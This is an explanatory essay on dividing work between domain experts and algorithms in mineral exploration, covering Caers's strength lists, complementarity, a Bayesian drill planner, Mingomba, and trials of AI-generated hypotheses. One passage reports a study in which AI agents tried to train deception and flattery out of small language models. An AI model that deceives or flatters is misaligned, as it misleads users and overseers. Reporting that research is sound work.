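# Human-in-the-loop machine learning for domain experts: dividing work between human judgement and algorithmic pattern detection

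## The case for splitting work between experts and algorithms

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people supply knowledge to a model, check its output, or make the decisions it informs. These people are often domain experts, who specialize in the subject of the data, such as geologists, radiologists, or weather forecasters. Data scientists build the models. Much of the interest in this arrangement comes from the hope that experts and algorithms make different mistakes and can compensate for each other's.

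Mineral exploration has produced an unusually explicit version of that hope. Jef Caers (2025), in *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration*, gives two lists. People, according to the Stanford researcher, are good at:

- proposing conceptual hypotheses about how minerals accumulated, that is, explanations stated before their details are known;
- working out how bodies of rock relate to each other in time and space;
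- spotting patterns in data with few variables;
- building elaborate deterministic models (a single version of the subsurface, with no range of alternatives) that stay geologically plausible.

They are not good at:

- reading thousands of documents and summarising them in time for a decision;
- finding patterns across many variables, or in complicated spatial data;
- avoiding cognitive bias, meaning systematic errors of judgement;
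- giving realistic estimates of uncertainty;
- making rational decisions when the outcome is uncertain.

Geologists looking for massive nickel sulphide, for example, plot magnesium oxide against nickel and judge the ground's potential from the scatter of points. Caers expects algorithms to find relationships among four or more variables that nobody has noticed, while the geologist concentrates on how the ore formed.

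The lists are the opinion of one researcher, Caers, who calls the essay a "personal perspective", describes the writing as subjective, and gives no measurements for any of the nine items. Caers's research group also has a stake in the outcome, since an industrial affiliates programme funds it and several exploration start-ups have come out of it. The group contributed to a large copper discovery in Zambia, but one discovery cannot show which of the nine items are true, so each needs testing.

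### What the algorithms do

A supervised model learns from labelled examples, cases for which someone has already recorded the right answer. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines a prediction task by its possible inputs, its possible answers, and a loss, a number for how wrong an answer is. Training adjusts the model until its total loss on the labelled examples is small. Caers describes work from 2002 in which neural networks learned how geophysical readings related to borehole measurements, which served as ground truth (the answers that count as correct). The networks then predicted the porosity of rock in areas without boreholes.

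Such a model usually produces a prediction score, which measures how strongly it favours an answer for a given case. On a mineral potential map, every pixel has a score. Caers reproduces a map of Canadian nickel, copper and cobalt potential whose pixels are five kilometres on a side, so a high score narrows the search to a district, which a geologist still has to search on the ground. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of ore only if the model is calibrated, so that about 70% of the pixels with that score hold ore.

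Unsupervised models work without labels. Clustering groups similar samples, and anomaly detection flags samples unlike the rest. The results come without an explanation, so a geologist has to decide whether an odd cluster marks a zone of chemically altered rock or a batch of samples that went to a different laboratory. Caers considers unsupervised methods that help experts generate competing hypotheses one of the two most important uses of AI in exploration. They are harder to evaluate than supervised models because there may be no recorded answer to compare a cluster with. A supervised model can be tested by holding back some labelled cases and counting the errors.

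### Three jobs under one name

People use "human in the loop" for three different jobs. A geologist supplies knowledge by writing down the shapes a buried intrusion could take before any model runs. A radiologist checks output by reviewing the marks a program has placed on a scan. A forecaster makes the decision to issue or withhold a warning after reading several models.

One person can supply a model's assumptions, check its output and make the final decision, but these tasks go wrong in different ways. A mistaken assumption affects every case the model handles afterwards. A tired checker misses particular errors. A decision-maker can ignore excellent advice. So evidence that radiologists catch a program's mistakes does very little to show whether geologists can supply useful assumptions.

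The lists suit the job of supplying knowledge best. They suit the job of deciding less well, because if people are poor at rational decisions under uncertainty, giving an expert the final say assigns them a task they do badly. Caers would combine expert judgement with numerical measures of uncertainty to propose drilling plans. Ferrario and colleagues describe medicine and the courts as settings where the person who consults an AI system remains accountable for the decision. That accountability is a reason to keep a person in charge even where doing so doesn't improve accuracy.

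### The argument in four premises

Caers does not set the case out as a formal argument. Written as one, it needs four premises:

1. Experts and algorithms have different strengths.
2. Those strengths are stable enough to plan around.
3. The work comes apart into separable pieces.
4. The handover between the parties loses little.

The conclusion is that the split beats either party alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and Ferrario and colleagues write it as

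$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}$$

where the three quantities are the errors that the pair, the human and the AI system make on the same set of cases. Augmentation asks for less, only that the expert does better with the algorithm than without it ($L_{HAI} < L_H$). A company can have augmentation and still lose accuracy by keeping the expert involved, if the algorithm alone would have done better than the pair.

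An example with invented numbers shows how far the premises depend on each other. Suppose a job has two steps, proposing an explanation and searching the data for signs of it, and succeeds only if both steps do. The expert gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 60%, while the algorithm gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 90%. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, either party alone completes the job correctly 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), and splitting the work raises this to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The split is therefore better than either party alone as long as the handover spoils less than a third of the jobs that would otherwise succeed. Now suppose the algorithm improves to 85% at proposing explanations and the expert's accuracy stays the same. The algorithm alone then succeeds 76.5% of the time, and the split does worse than that if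 the handover spoils more than about 6% of the jobs that would otherwise succeed.

#### Evidence that would count against each premise

Giving experts and algorithms the same cases and comparing their errors is a fairly straightforward way to test whether they have different strengths. Ferrario and colleagues cite research in which people and AI models often made different kinds of errors. A finding that the algorithm matches the expert on every item, or that the two fail on the same cases, would be evidence against different strengths. A gap in average accuracy does not show whether their strengths differ. If a model is right on 90% of cases and an expert on 70%, and the model is also right on every case the expert gets right, the expert adds no correct answers.

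The fact that companies employ both people and AI doesn't show that the two make each other more productive at a particular task. In the economic model of *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mix can arise because the two cost the same, or because some further constraint favours a combination.

Stability looks like the weakest premise at present. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which AI systems quickly overtook experts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model 39%, but leading models passed the experts within roughly a year. On GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins 15% when the benchmark was released in 2023. AI agents' scores have risen substantially since. Margondai and colleagues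 still count reasoning about novel problems among the human strengths, but add that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

These are general tests, and an exam score does not directly measure skill at reading drill core. But they make it hard to assume that a human strength listed in 2025 will still be one when a multi-year exploration programme ends. Direct evidence against the premise would be a split that outperformed both the expert and the algorithm working alone when a company adopted it, but stopped doing so after a model update. Ferrario and colleagues say that researchers understand this kind of stability poorly, and that complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known.

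Caers's own account of exploration gives a reason to doubt that the work divides into separable pieces. In the usual workflow, specialists run an inversion, which calculates a single model of the rock below from readings at the surface, and a geologist then interprets the model. Many different arrangements of rock fit the same readings, so the inversion includes extra mathematical terms to choose among them, and those terms already carry vague geological assumptions. The geologist then applies geological knowledge a second time, to a model that those assumptions helped to shape. Caers calls this circular reasoning and would have geologists state the plausible shapes before anyone runs the inversion. More generally, if repeated exchange between expert and algorithm clearly works better than a single pass from one to the other, the pieces were never separable in the way the premise requires.

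Dividing work between experts and algorithms creates difficulties that are easy to overlook. A geologist's hypothesis starts as a diagram and a description, and someone has to turn it into numbers. Caers calls that translation the most challenging part of the scheme. As staff move on, the reasons behind an interpretation are lost, and colleagues start to treat the interpreted shape as data. Ferrario and colleagues add that working together means longer decision times, extra training and constant monitoring. They also point out that the standard measure of complementarity records whether the pair does better than either alone, but not by how much or with how much extra time and work.

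A fair test of splitting work between experts and algorithms would count the hours spent specifying and checking the work as well as the errors in the result. Margondai and colleagues interpret the experiments as showing that simply pairing an expert with an algorithm often does worse than the better of the two alone. A laborious handover would produce that result, but so would an expert and an algorithm that fail on the same cases.

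### An older list and its critics

The idea of dividing work this way goes back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air traffic control. The report listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Four of the six human strengths have rough counterparts in the lists from mineral exploration.

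| Ability | 1951 list | 2025 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from evidence to a general explanation | People better | People good |
| Perceiving patterns | People better | People good with few variables, poor with many |
| Storing much information and recalling what is relevant | People better | People poor at digesting thousands of documents |
| Exercising judgement | People better | People poor at rational decisions under uncertainty |

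The wordings differ, so the match is loose, but only the top row is unchanged after seventy-four years. The 1951 report did qualify its list by saying that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

The best-known objection to allocation lists applies whether or not machines improve. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that the lists treat automation as substitution, as if a machine could take over one part of a job without changing the rest. In their view, automation "transforms human practice" and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the trouble to comparing people with machines at all, which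 leads designers to try to make people perform more reliably like machines.

If this is right, it undermines two premises. Splitting the work changes the expert's strengths, which were measured before the split. A geologist who used to plot the data by hand and now receives a ranked list of anomalies spends less time with the raw measurements, and the geologist's hypotheses may have come from working with them.

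There is some evidence that relying on automation weakens people's skills, though all of it is arguable. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of nineteen experienced endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI assistance. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. Research on pilots is more worrying for the proposed split. Automation left their manual skills largely intact but eroded their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which are close to the abilities that the split reserves for experts. By contrast, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found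 that pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem solving.

Defenders of task allocation reply that it need not be all or nothing. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and let designers automate each stage to a different degree. An exploration company could automate the analysis of a survey almost completely but let software only suggest where to drill. When critics dismissed the framework as "abracadabra", the three researchers replied that the critics had misdescribed it and that its supporting concepts, such as mental workload and trust in automation, are measurable. According to slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works but greater problems when it fails,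 and making the automation's workings visible to the operator could reduce those problems.

De Winter and Dodou defend the 1951 list. They point out that the report warned, decades before the critics, that people make poor monitors and that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose skill. They also complain that theories of human–machine partnership never specify whether to automate a given function. That complaint seems fair, since a company still has to decide who ranks the anomalies. But De Winter and Dodou treat the list as a theory that explains which functions engineers have already automated, and say that it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. A company needs that guidance if it is to plan work around a list of expert strengths and weaknesses. The refined models also have limits as guides. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex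 process control, report that human factors models were of little use in predicting how people and automation would perform.

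## Forming hypotheses about causes

The first human strength on Caers's list is proposing conceptual hypotheses about how minerals accumulated. Caers also helped to build a drill planner that depends on this strength, described in *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (Mern, Corso and colleagues, 2024). Geologists state the hypotheses, and the software works out where to drill. The evidence on whether the hypotheses have to come from people has changed a lot since 2024.

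### Hypotheses, predictions and fitted models

Mern and colleagues define a hypothesis as a statement of assumed truth. Their example comes from the Copperbelt of central Africa, where the richest copper lies in thin layers of shale up to 1,500 metres underground. Geologists broadly agree that salty fluids carried the copper out of an oxidised source rock and deposited it in chemically reduced rock. Where the crust stretches, a block can sink between faults and form a basin, or graben, in which the copper-bearing layer is thicker. "Faults here created a graben" is a conceptual hypothesis, and it does not specify how long the faults are or where they run.

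A prediction is about a particular observation, such as the copper grade in the next drill hole, and it can be right for the wrong reason. A fitted model is one complete map of the deposit, adjusted to match the holes drilled so far. A huge number of such maps are compatible with a single hypothesis, and maps based on rival hypotheses can fit the same holes.

Geologists are uncertain both about which hypothesis is true (epistemic uncertainty) and about the details if it is true (aleatory uncertainty). An earlier version of the planner handled only uncertainty about details and was built on the assumption that geologists already had the right hypothesis.

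### Falsification

Falsifying a hypothesis means showing that it cannot account for the data. Caers takes the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should try to refute theories rather than collect observations that agree with them.

Suppose a geologist proposes that an area contains exactly one graben with straight sides, and that the copper-bearing layer is thick inside it and thin outside. Finding a thin layer in one hole does not falsify this, because the graben could be somewhere else. But if three holes in a straight line show a thick layer, then a thin one, then a thick one, no single graben could produce that result, wherever it lies. The geologist could add that erosion later thinned the layer at the middle hole, but that would be a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

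Caers applies the same reasoning to probabilities. A prior, the set of probabilities held before new data arrive, fails if none of the models drawn from it can reproduce the data to within measurement error. Caers also wants geologists to say in advance which results would count against a hypothesis. A hypothesis that survives is only the best one so far, and Popper's method doesn't specify how to replace one that fails.

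### How the drill planner works

Mern and colleagues start with four hypotheses, one for each combination of one or two grabens and one or two geochemical zones, which are areas where copper-bearing fluids enriched the rock. They simplify the deposit to a flat map of 32 by 32 cells. Each cell has a thickness and a grade, and multiplying the two gives the amount of mineralisation.

Next, each hypothesis becomes a recipe for generating maps at random:

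$$f(H, D_{chem}, D_{grab}, Th, g) = P(H)\,f(D_{chem}\mid H)\,f(D_{grab}\mid H)\,f(Th\mid D_{grab})\,f(g\mid D_{chem})$$

The software picks a hypothesis $H$ with probability $P(H)$ and places the geochemical zones $D_{chem}$ and grabens $D_{grab}$ specified by that hypothesis at random positions. It then assigns each cell a thickness $Th$, which averages 7.5 units inside a graben and 1.0 outside, and a grade $g$, which averages 0.085 inside a zone and zero outside. Neighbouring cells get similar values. The software leaves out the salty fluids and the source rock, and keeps only the number of zones and grabens and their typical thicknesses and grades from the geologists' causal story.

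Drilling then changes the probabilities. After each hole the planner applies Bayes' rule:

$$b(s') \propto L(o \mid s', a)\, b(s)$$

- $s$ is a possible state of the world before the hole, meaning a hypothesis, a map of the deposit and the positions of the drill holes.
- $s'$ is the corresponding state after the hole. Drilling does not change the geology, so only the record of holes differs.
- $a$ is the action, here the place drilled.
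- $o$ is the observation, the thickness and grade found there.
- $b(s)$ is the belief, the probability given to $s$ before the hole (the prior), and $b(s')$ is the probability afterwards (the posterior).
- $L(o \mid s', a)$ is the likelihood, or how probable that observation would be if $s'$ were true and the hole went to $a$.
- $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The software multiplies likelihood by prior for every state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

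An example with invented numbers and only two hypotheses shows the effect. The hypotheses, that there is one graben or that there are two, start at 50% each. A hole drilled far from the known graben hits a thick layer, which had a 10% chance of happening with one graben and a 40% chance with two. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.05 and 0.20, which rescale to 20% and 80%. Another hole with the same likelihoods would move the probabilities to about 6% and 94%. The real planner works with a random sample of possible maps because there are far too many to list.

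In the last step, the planner recommends drilling another hole, abandoning the project or developing it. For each option it estimates the expected reward, which is the revenue from ore above a minimum grade less the costs of mining and drilling, averaged over the current beliefs. The estimate for another hole includes the value of the better decisions its result would allow later. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, because the planner acts in sequence without ever seeing the true state. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially, so the planner solves the problem approximately and solves it again after every hole.

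This is why a hole with little chance of hitting ore can still be the best one to drill. Suppose a mine would earn 100 under one hypothesis and lose 60 under another, and both are equally likely. Building it immediately has an expected value of 20. Drilling a hole that costs 1 and shows which hypothesis is true raises this to 49, because the company then builds the mine only if it would be profitable. According to Mern and colleagues, small exploration companies often have an incentive to drill where they expect to hit ore instead, because investors provide more money when they do.

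### When every hypothesis is wrong

The update can only move probability among the hypotheses that someone has stated. If all of them are wrong, it will still favour the least bad one. Mern and colleagues think this is the usual situation, and expect that early hypotheses in a real project will more likely than not be false. This suggests that geologists' strength is in producing and revising hypotheses, rather than in getting them right.

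The problem is hard to notice because a tiny likelihood does not by itself show that a hypothesis is false. The bell curves in the model never give any observation a probability of exactly zero, and a long run of observations is very improbable even under the true hypothesis. For example, ten independent results with a 10% chance each have a joint probability of one in ten billion.

The solution is to add a "null" hypothesis of pure noise. Under it, thickness and grade have roughly the right range of values, but the values in neighbouring cells are unrelated. This hypothesis is known to be false, because geology is not random. If it still fits the drilling results much better than every human hypothesis, the experts are missing something basic, and the software prompts them to reconsider. In one simulated example, two wrong hypotheses failed after two drill holes and a third after seven,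 while the correct one survived.

Outperforming noise is a fairly weak test, though, because a hypothesis with the right grabens but the wrong chemistry could do so for a long time. Mern and colleagues also gave their noise a spread of values similar to that of the true deposit, which a company would not know before drilling.

### Results on simulated deposits

Mern and colleagues tested the planner on 17 simulated deposits, each with two grabens and two geochemical zones. The baseline was to drill a regular grid of 36 holes and then decide whether to develop or abandon the deposit. When the planner had all four hypotheses, it reached the same accuracy with fewer than half as many holes, and on one deposit it needed nine.

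The researchers then removed the correct hypothesis. In an example without the noise check, the planner could not represent a second zone of enriched rock. It classed a very profitable deposit as unprofitable and recommended abandoning it. With the noise check, the planner's holes exposed the false hypotheses sooner, on average, than the grid did. The grid, at its spacing, never revealed that all the hypotheses were wrong. The planner was maximising expected profit, so falsifying the hypotheses was a by-product.

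The grid is a weak baseline because it required drilling all 36 holes before anyone could decide, so some of the saving must come from stopping early rather than from choosing better places. A geologist who picked holes one at a time would be a stronger baseline. The simulated deposits also came from the same equations that the planner uses, with almost no measurement error, and the researchers chose both the true deposits and the hypotheses. The simulations therefore give some idea of how much a good set of hypotheses helps, but not of how often geologists would come up with one.

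Three of the five researchers list KoBold Metals, the company that uses the planner, as an affiliation, but the paper declares no conflict of interest. The simulation code is public, but the researchers withheld the data from the real site, citing continuing appraisal and mine planning.

### Mingomba

The real site is Mingomba, a copper deposit in Zambia with grades above 5%. AI helped to plan drilling in the rich part of a deposit that companies had already drilled, a narrower role than news coverage in 2024 suggested when it presented Mingomba as a discovery. According to Caers, the team began by re-analysing old drilling results with newer tools. They formed new hypotheses, including that part of the deposit had a higher grade than anyone had considered before. The planner then helped to choose a sequence of holes, initially in part to find out how far the high-grade rock extended.

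It is hard to say how much the geologists and the data analysis each contributed to the new hypothesis. Nobody drilled the same ground both ways, so it is impossible to know how many holes a grid would have needed.

Ncube (2026), in *A Gates- and Altman-Backed Miner Breaks Ground in Zambia*, reported on 2 July 2026 that KoBold had since broken ground on a $2.3 billion mine at Mingomba. This is good evidence that investors have confidence in the copper deposit, but weak evidence about the planner.

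### Hypotheses from AI in the laboratory

Mern and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "there is currently no AI that can magically invent new hypotheses", and left the job to people "at least for now". Even then, this was too strong as a general statement. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* describes the earlier Robot Scientist, which proposed explanations of what particular genes do, designed experiments to test them and used laboratory robots to run the experiments. It could only propose explanations that fitted its formal model of metabolism, whereas language models are not limited to a fixed set of explanations.

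Some suggestions from large language models work. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that might act together against breast cancer cells. Three of the first 12 pairs scored above the positive controls, which are treatments expected to work and included for comparison. GPT-4 then used these results to suggest four more pairs, three of which had positive synergy scores.

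Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, went further with a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked drugs for leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. When the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, one of the three they tested, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against the non-leukaemia control. But it was less potent against two other leukaemia lines than against the control, so it is far from being a treatment.

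Few of these experiments compare the AI with a human expert. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* notes that comparisons between AI and expert hypotheses remain limited. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a small one. The researchers asked Co-Scientist how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to liver scarring. It suggested three drug targets, and blocking two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of the researchers had picked two other targets from the literature, and neither worked. But the comparison involves only one scientist, and if chance had decided which two of the five targets worked, both would have been among the AI's three 30% of the time.

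Most of these successes are also predictions rather than explanations. A drug can kill leukaemia cells for some reason other than the one proposed. Co-Scientist's best result on causes concerns pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces interact with the tails of many different viruses that infect bacteria, which widens the range of species they can reach. A research group had already found this experimentally but had not published it. Co-Scientist produced the hypothesis in two days, which is impressive, but the researchers had picked the question after finding the answer, and knowing which question to ask is a large part of forming a hypothesis.

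AI systems do less well on broader tests of causal explanation. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) gives AI agents observations and scores the mechanisms they propose. The best set-up, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below a reference hypothesis on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Giving agents written scientific guidance made some of them faster but did not consistently improve their explanations. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that registered its hypotheses before seeing data from human participants. In a study of visual memory, two of its five hypotheses were partly supported and the other three were not supported. Researchers' hypotheses fail too, and a system whose hypotheses never failed would probably be proposing trivial ones, so this result is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison.

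### AI and expert ideas after someone has tried them

A hypothesis can seem promising but fail when tested. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore had people carry out research ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language technology, with 19 ideas from experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project. Reviewers then scored the results out of ten without knowing where the ideas came from.

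| Score | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the expert ideas on every measure and finished behind. Their scores fell significantly further, but the final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea counted once. The trial therefore does not establish that the experts' ideas were better, but it does show that reviewers initially overrated the AI ideas, which casts doubt on any comparison that relies only on reviewers' opinions of untested ideas. The trial also used a model that is now several generations old.

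A newer trial had the opposite result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small language models. The team also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

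Chen and colleagues ran another comparison that matters more for dividing the work, because it comes close to directly testing the proposal that experts should supply the hypothesis and leave the searching to the machine. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas brought no measurable improvement.

How well that applies to geology depends largely on how much time and money a test takes. The agents got an automatic score after about half an hour of training, so they could try many bad ideas. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because software can check a proof. An exploration company that drills to 1,500 metres cannot test 150 guesses, so the quality of its first few hypotheses matters much more.

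Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results. These experts found that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, but they rejected both AI papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

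The agents went wrong mostly in testing their hypotheses. They used small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and they dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a handful of signals, found none that worked and concluded that none existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents rejected hypotheses on evidence too weak to falsify them. Mern and colleagues' noise check guards against the opposite mistake, keeping a hypothesis that the data have already ruled out.

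This evidence is early, because it comes from two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

### Range and selection

The abandoned deposit in the simulations suggests that the worst flaw in a set of hypotheses is leaving out the true one, so it matters how widely AI systems search. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how far new ideas moved from the papers that prompted them. The average distance was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same work, and the difference held in all twelve fields studied. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since people often cite a paper in passing and write about something else. If the pattern is real, an AI system could produce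 a long list of geological hypotheses that are all variations on the published ones.

Other comparisons also find AI weaker on the specific idea than on the general topic. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) checked AI proposals against the choices made in human papers. Even the best proposal for each paper fully matched only 12% of the checklist items on method, compared with 42% of those on the broad problem, but a different method is not necessarily a worse one. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 29% of the quality gap between AI and human papers to execution and the rest to ideas. This seems to conflict with the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents had reasonable ideas but tested them badly. The relative importance of ideas and execution probably varies by field.

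*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that experts are the right people to choose among hypotheses, whoever proposes them. In the study, 48 journal editors and board members read short pitches for management research and guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each piece of work. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. A small language model trained on past publications was right 59.2% of the time, and general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. Guesses were scored against the journal's standing, so the trained model may simply have learned what editors like. This is a weaker test than drilling, which checks whether a hypothesis about the ground is true.

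None of these trials involved geology, but in the fields they covered, AI systems can now propose hypotheses too. The case for relying on geologists now rests on the expense of tests in exploration and on how hard it is for an AI system to get much of the evidence. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, which rarely include negative results, whereas Caers describes a century of knowledge about ore deposits that is partly in forgotten paper reports. Some of the geologist's advantage may therefore come from access to information rather than better reasoning. If so, it will shrink as companies and governments digitise their archives. A fair test could borrow the design of Kirgis and colleagues. Geologists and an AI system would receive the same old drilling records from a site whose newer results are still confidential, and each would give hypotheses before receiving the results from the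 later holes.

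## Interpreting evidence in space and time

The second strength on Caers's list is working out how bodies of rock relate to each other in time and space. This means inferring a structure or a sequence of events from partial observations. A geologist with a few boreholes and some surface readings has to decide what lies between the holes and which fault moved first. Hurricane forecasters similarly use satellite images and a few aircraft passes to judge how a storm is organised and where it will go.

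Experts are usually trusted to interpret this kind of evidence because they know which arrangements can occur in nature. Sediment settles in roughly flat layers, so a steeply tilted layer must have moved since, and a fault that cuts a layer must be younger than the layer. Rules like these exclude a huge number of structures that would otherwise match the readings, but many usually remain.

### Why one dataset fits many structures

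Gravity surveys are a simple example. A buried body that is denser than the rock around it slightly increases gravity at the surface. Directly above a sphere, the increase is

$$g = \frac{4}{3}\pi G\,\frac{\Delta\rho\,R^3}{z^2}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $\Delta\rho$ is the sphere's extra density, $R$ is its radius and $z$ is the depth of its centre.

Two buried spheres each have a radius of 50 metres. One is centred 100 metres down and is 200 kilograms per cubic metre denser than its surroundings. The other is centred 200 metres down and is 800 kilograms per cubic metre denser. Doubling the depth cuts the gravitational pull to a quarter, but quadrupling the extra density restores it, so the gravity readings directly above the two spheres are identical.

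More readings help in this case, because a hundred metres to one side the shallow sphere's signal drops to 35% of its peak and the deep sphere's to only 72%. But they can't separate the deep sphere from a third one, also centred at 200 metres, that has twice the radius and an extra density of only 100. These two have the same extra mass, and a uniform sphere's pull on anything outside it depends only on its mass and the position of its centre, so their readings match everywhere on the surface, even with perfect instruments. The small dense sphere could be ore and the large one a slightly heavy but worthless rock. A geologist might know that one of them is implausible in the area, but otherwise someone has to drill to find out which is there.

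Caers shows the same problem in an electromagnetic survey, which detects rock that conducts electricity. A large loop of wire transmits a signal into the ground, and 19 receivers along a line record the magnetic field that conductive rock produces in response. Each takes readings at about a dozen successive times, for a few hundred readings in all, and receivers 11 to 14 show a clear anomaly. The model of the ground has 40,500 cells, each with an unknown conductivity.

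The usual inversion gave a single model with one intrusion outlined on it. Caers's alternative assumes only that conductivity stays within known ranges and that neighbouring cells tend to be alike, without fixing how far the similarity extends or in which direction. It produced many models that matched the readings just as well. Their possible intrusions varied in shape, size and orientation, and all differed greatly from the one in the single model. Caers has often seen companies drill based on one model, hit nothing of interest and move on to the next anomaly without working out why.

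KoBold, the company behind the Zambian mine, also works with a range of models. In *AI Hunts for Hidden Minerals*, its co-founders Goldman and House (2023) explain that these models have few parameters, such as the number of conductive bodies and their depth, orientation and conductivity, and produce a probability for each combination. At one hole in northern Quebec, the company's data scientists predicted a conductive body between 130 and 170 metres down, and the drill reached highly conductive rock at 146 metres. Eight of the ten holes drilled that summer hit nickel sulphide. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself, and Goldman and House do not say how often its depth predictions were wrong. Geologists also helped to choose every hole, so the results don't show how much the geologists and the models each contributed.

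Both approaches still use geological knowledge, because someone has to decide which models to allow, but they remove the step in which a geologist picks one structure. Whether removing that step is a loss depends on how well geologists pick structures.

### Geologists and a seismic image with a known answer

Geologists rarely learn the true structure of the ground they interpret, so their accuracy is hard to measure. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, avoided this problem by building a geological model on a computer and calculating its seismic image, the picture geologists would get from the echoes of sound waves. In the model, the crust first stretched and rock slid down a fault, then the crust shortened and pushed the rock back up the same fault. Geologists call this sequence inversion, which is unrelated to the calculation of the same name.

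In 2005 and 2006, 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities interpreted a printed copy of the image. Only 10% correctly identified a single fault that had reversed direction. Counting everyone who showed both stretching and shortening somewhere in the image raises the correct share to 21%. The most common answer, at 26%, was shortening alone.

Picking at random from the five main settings that the researchers used to sort the answers would have been right 20% of the time. Comparing the participants with that rate is a little harsh, because the researchers could not tell which setting 32% of them had in mind and counted those answers as wrong. Of the remaining participants, 31% were right.

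Experience made no visible difference, as 76% of students were wrong and so were 76% of participants with more than 15 years of experience. Specialists in inversion did only slightly better than everyone else, with 25% correct against 20%. Two veterans at a petroleum conference marked the same features as faults, although the model had no faults there. Each drew the kind of fault they specialised in, one caused by shortening and the other by stretching. This looks like confirmation bias, but across the whole group people's specialisms were only weakly linked to their answers.

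The test was harder than real work in some ways. Participants did not know where in the world the image came from, although many asked, and they could not collect more data or check whether undoing the fault movements returned the layers to a sensible starting position. Several other interpretations were geologically sound, so some of the "wrong" answers were reasonable. This ambiguity is a good reason not to rely on one geologist's interpretation, even a senior geologist's.

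Participants who used more techniques were right more often. The techniques included tracing layers, marking features such as faults, adding notes and arrows, and sketching how the structure developed. Of those who used one technique, 13% were right, compared with 25% of those who used two and 52% of those who used three. Both people who used four were right. Bond and colleagues think the number of techniques reflects how closely someone examined the image. If so, telling a careless interpreter to use a third technique may not help much. *Structural models*, by Bond, Shipton and colleagues, suggests ways to improve interpretation workflows, but showing which techniques cause the improvement would take an experiment that assigned them at random.

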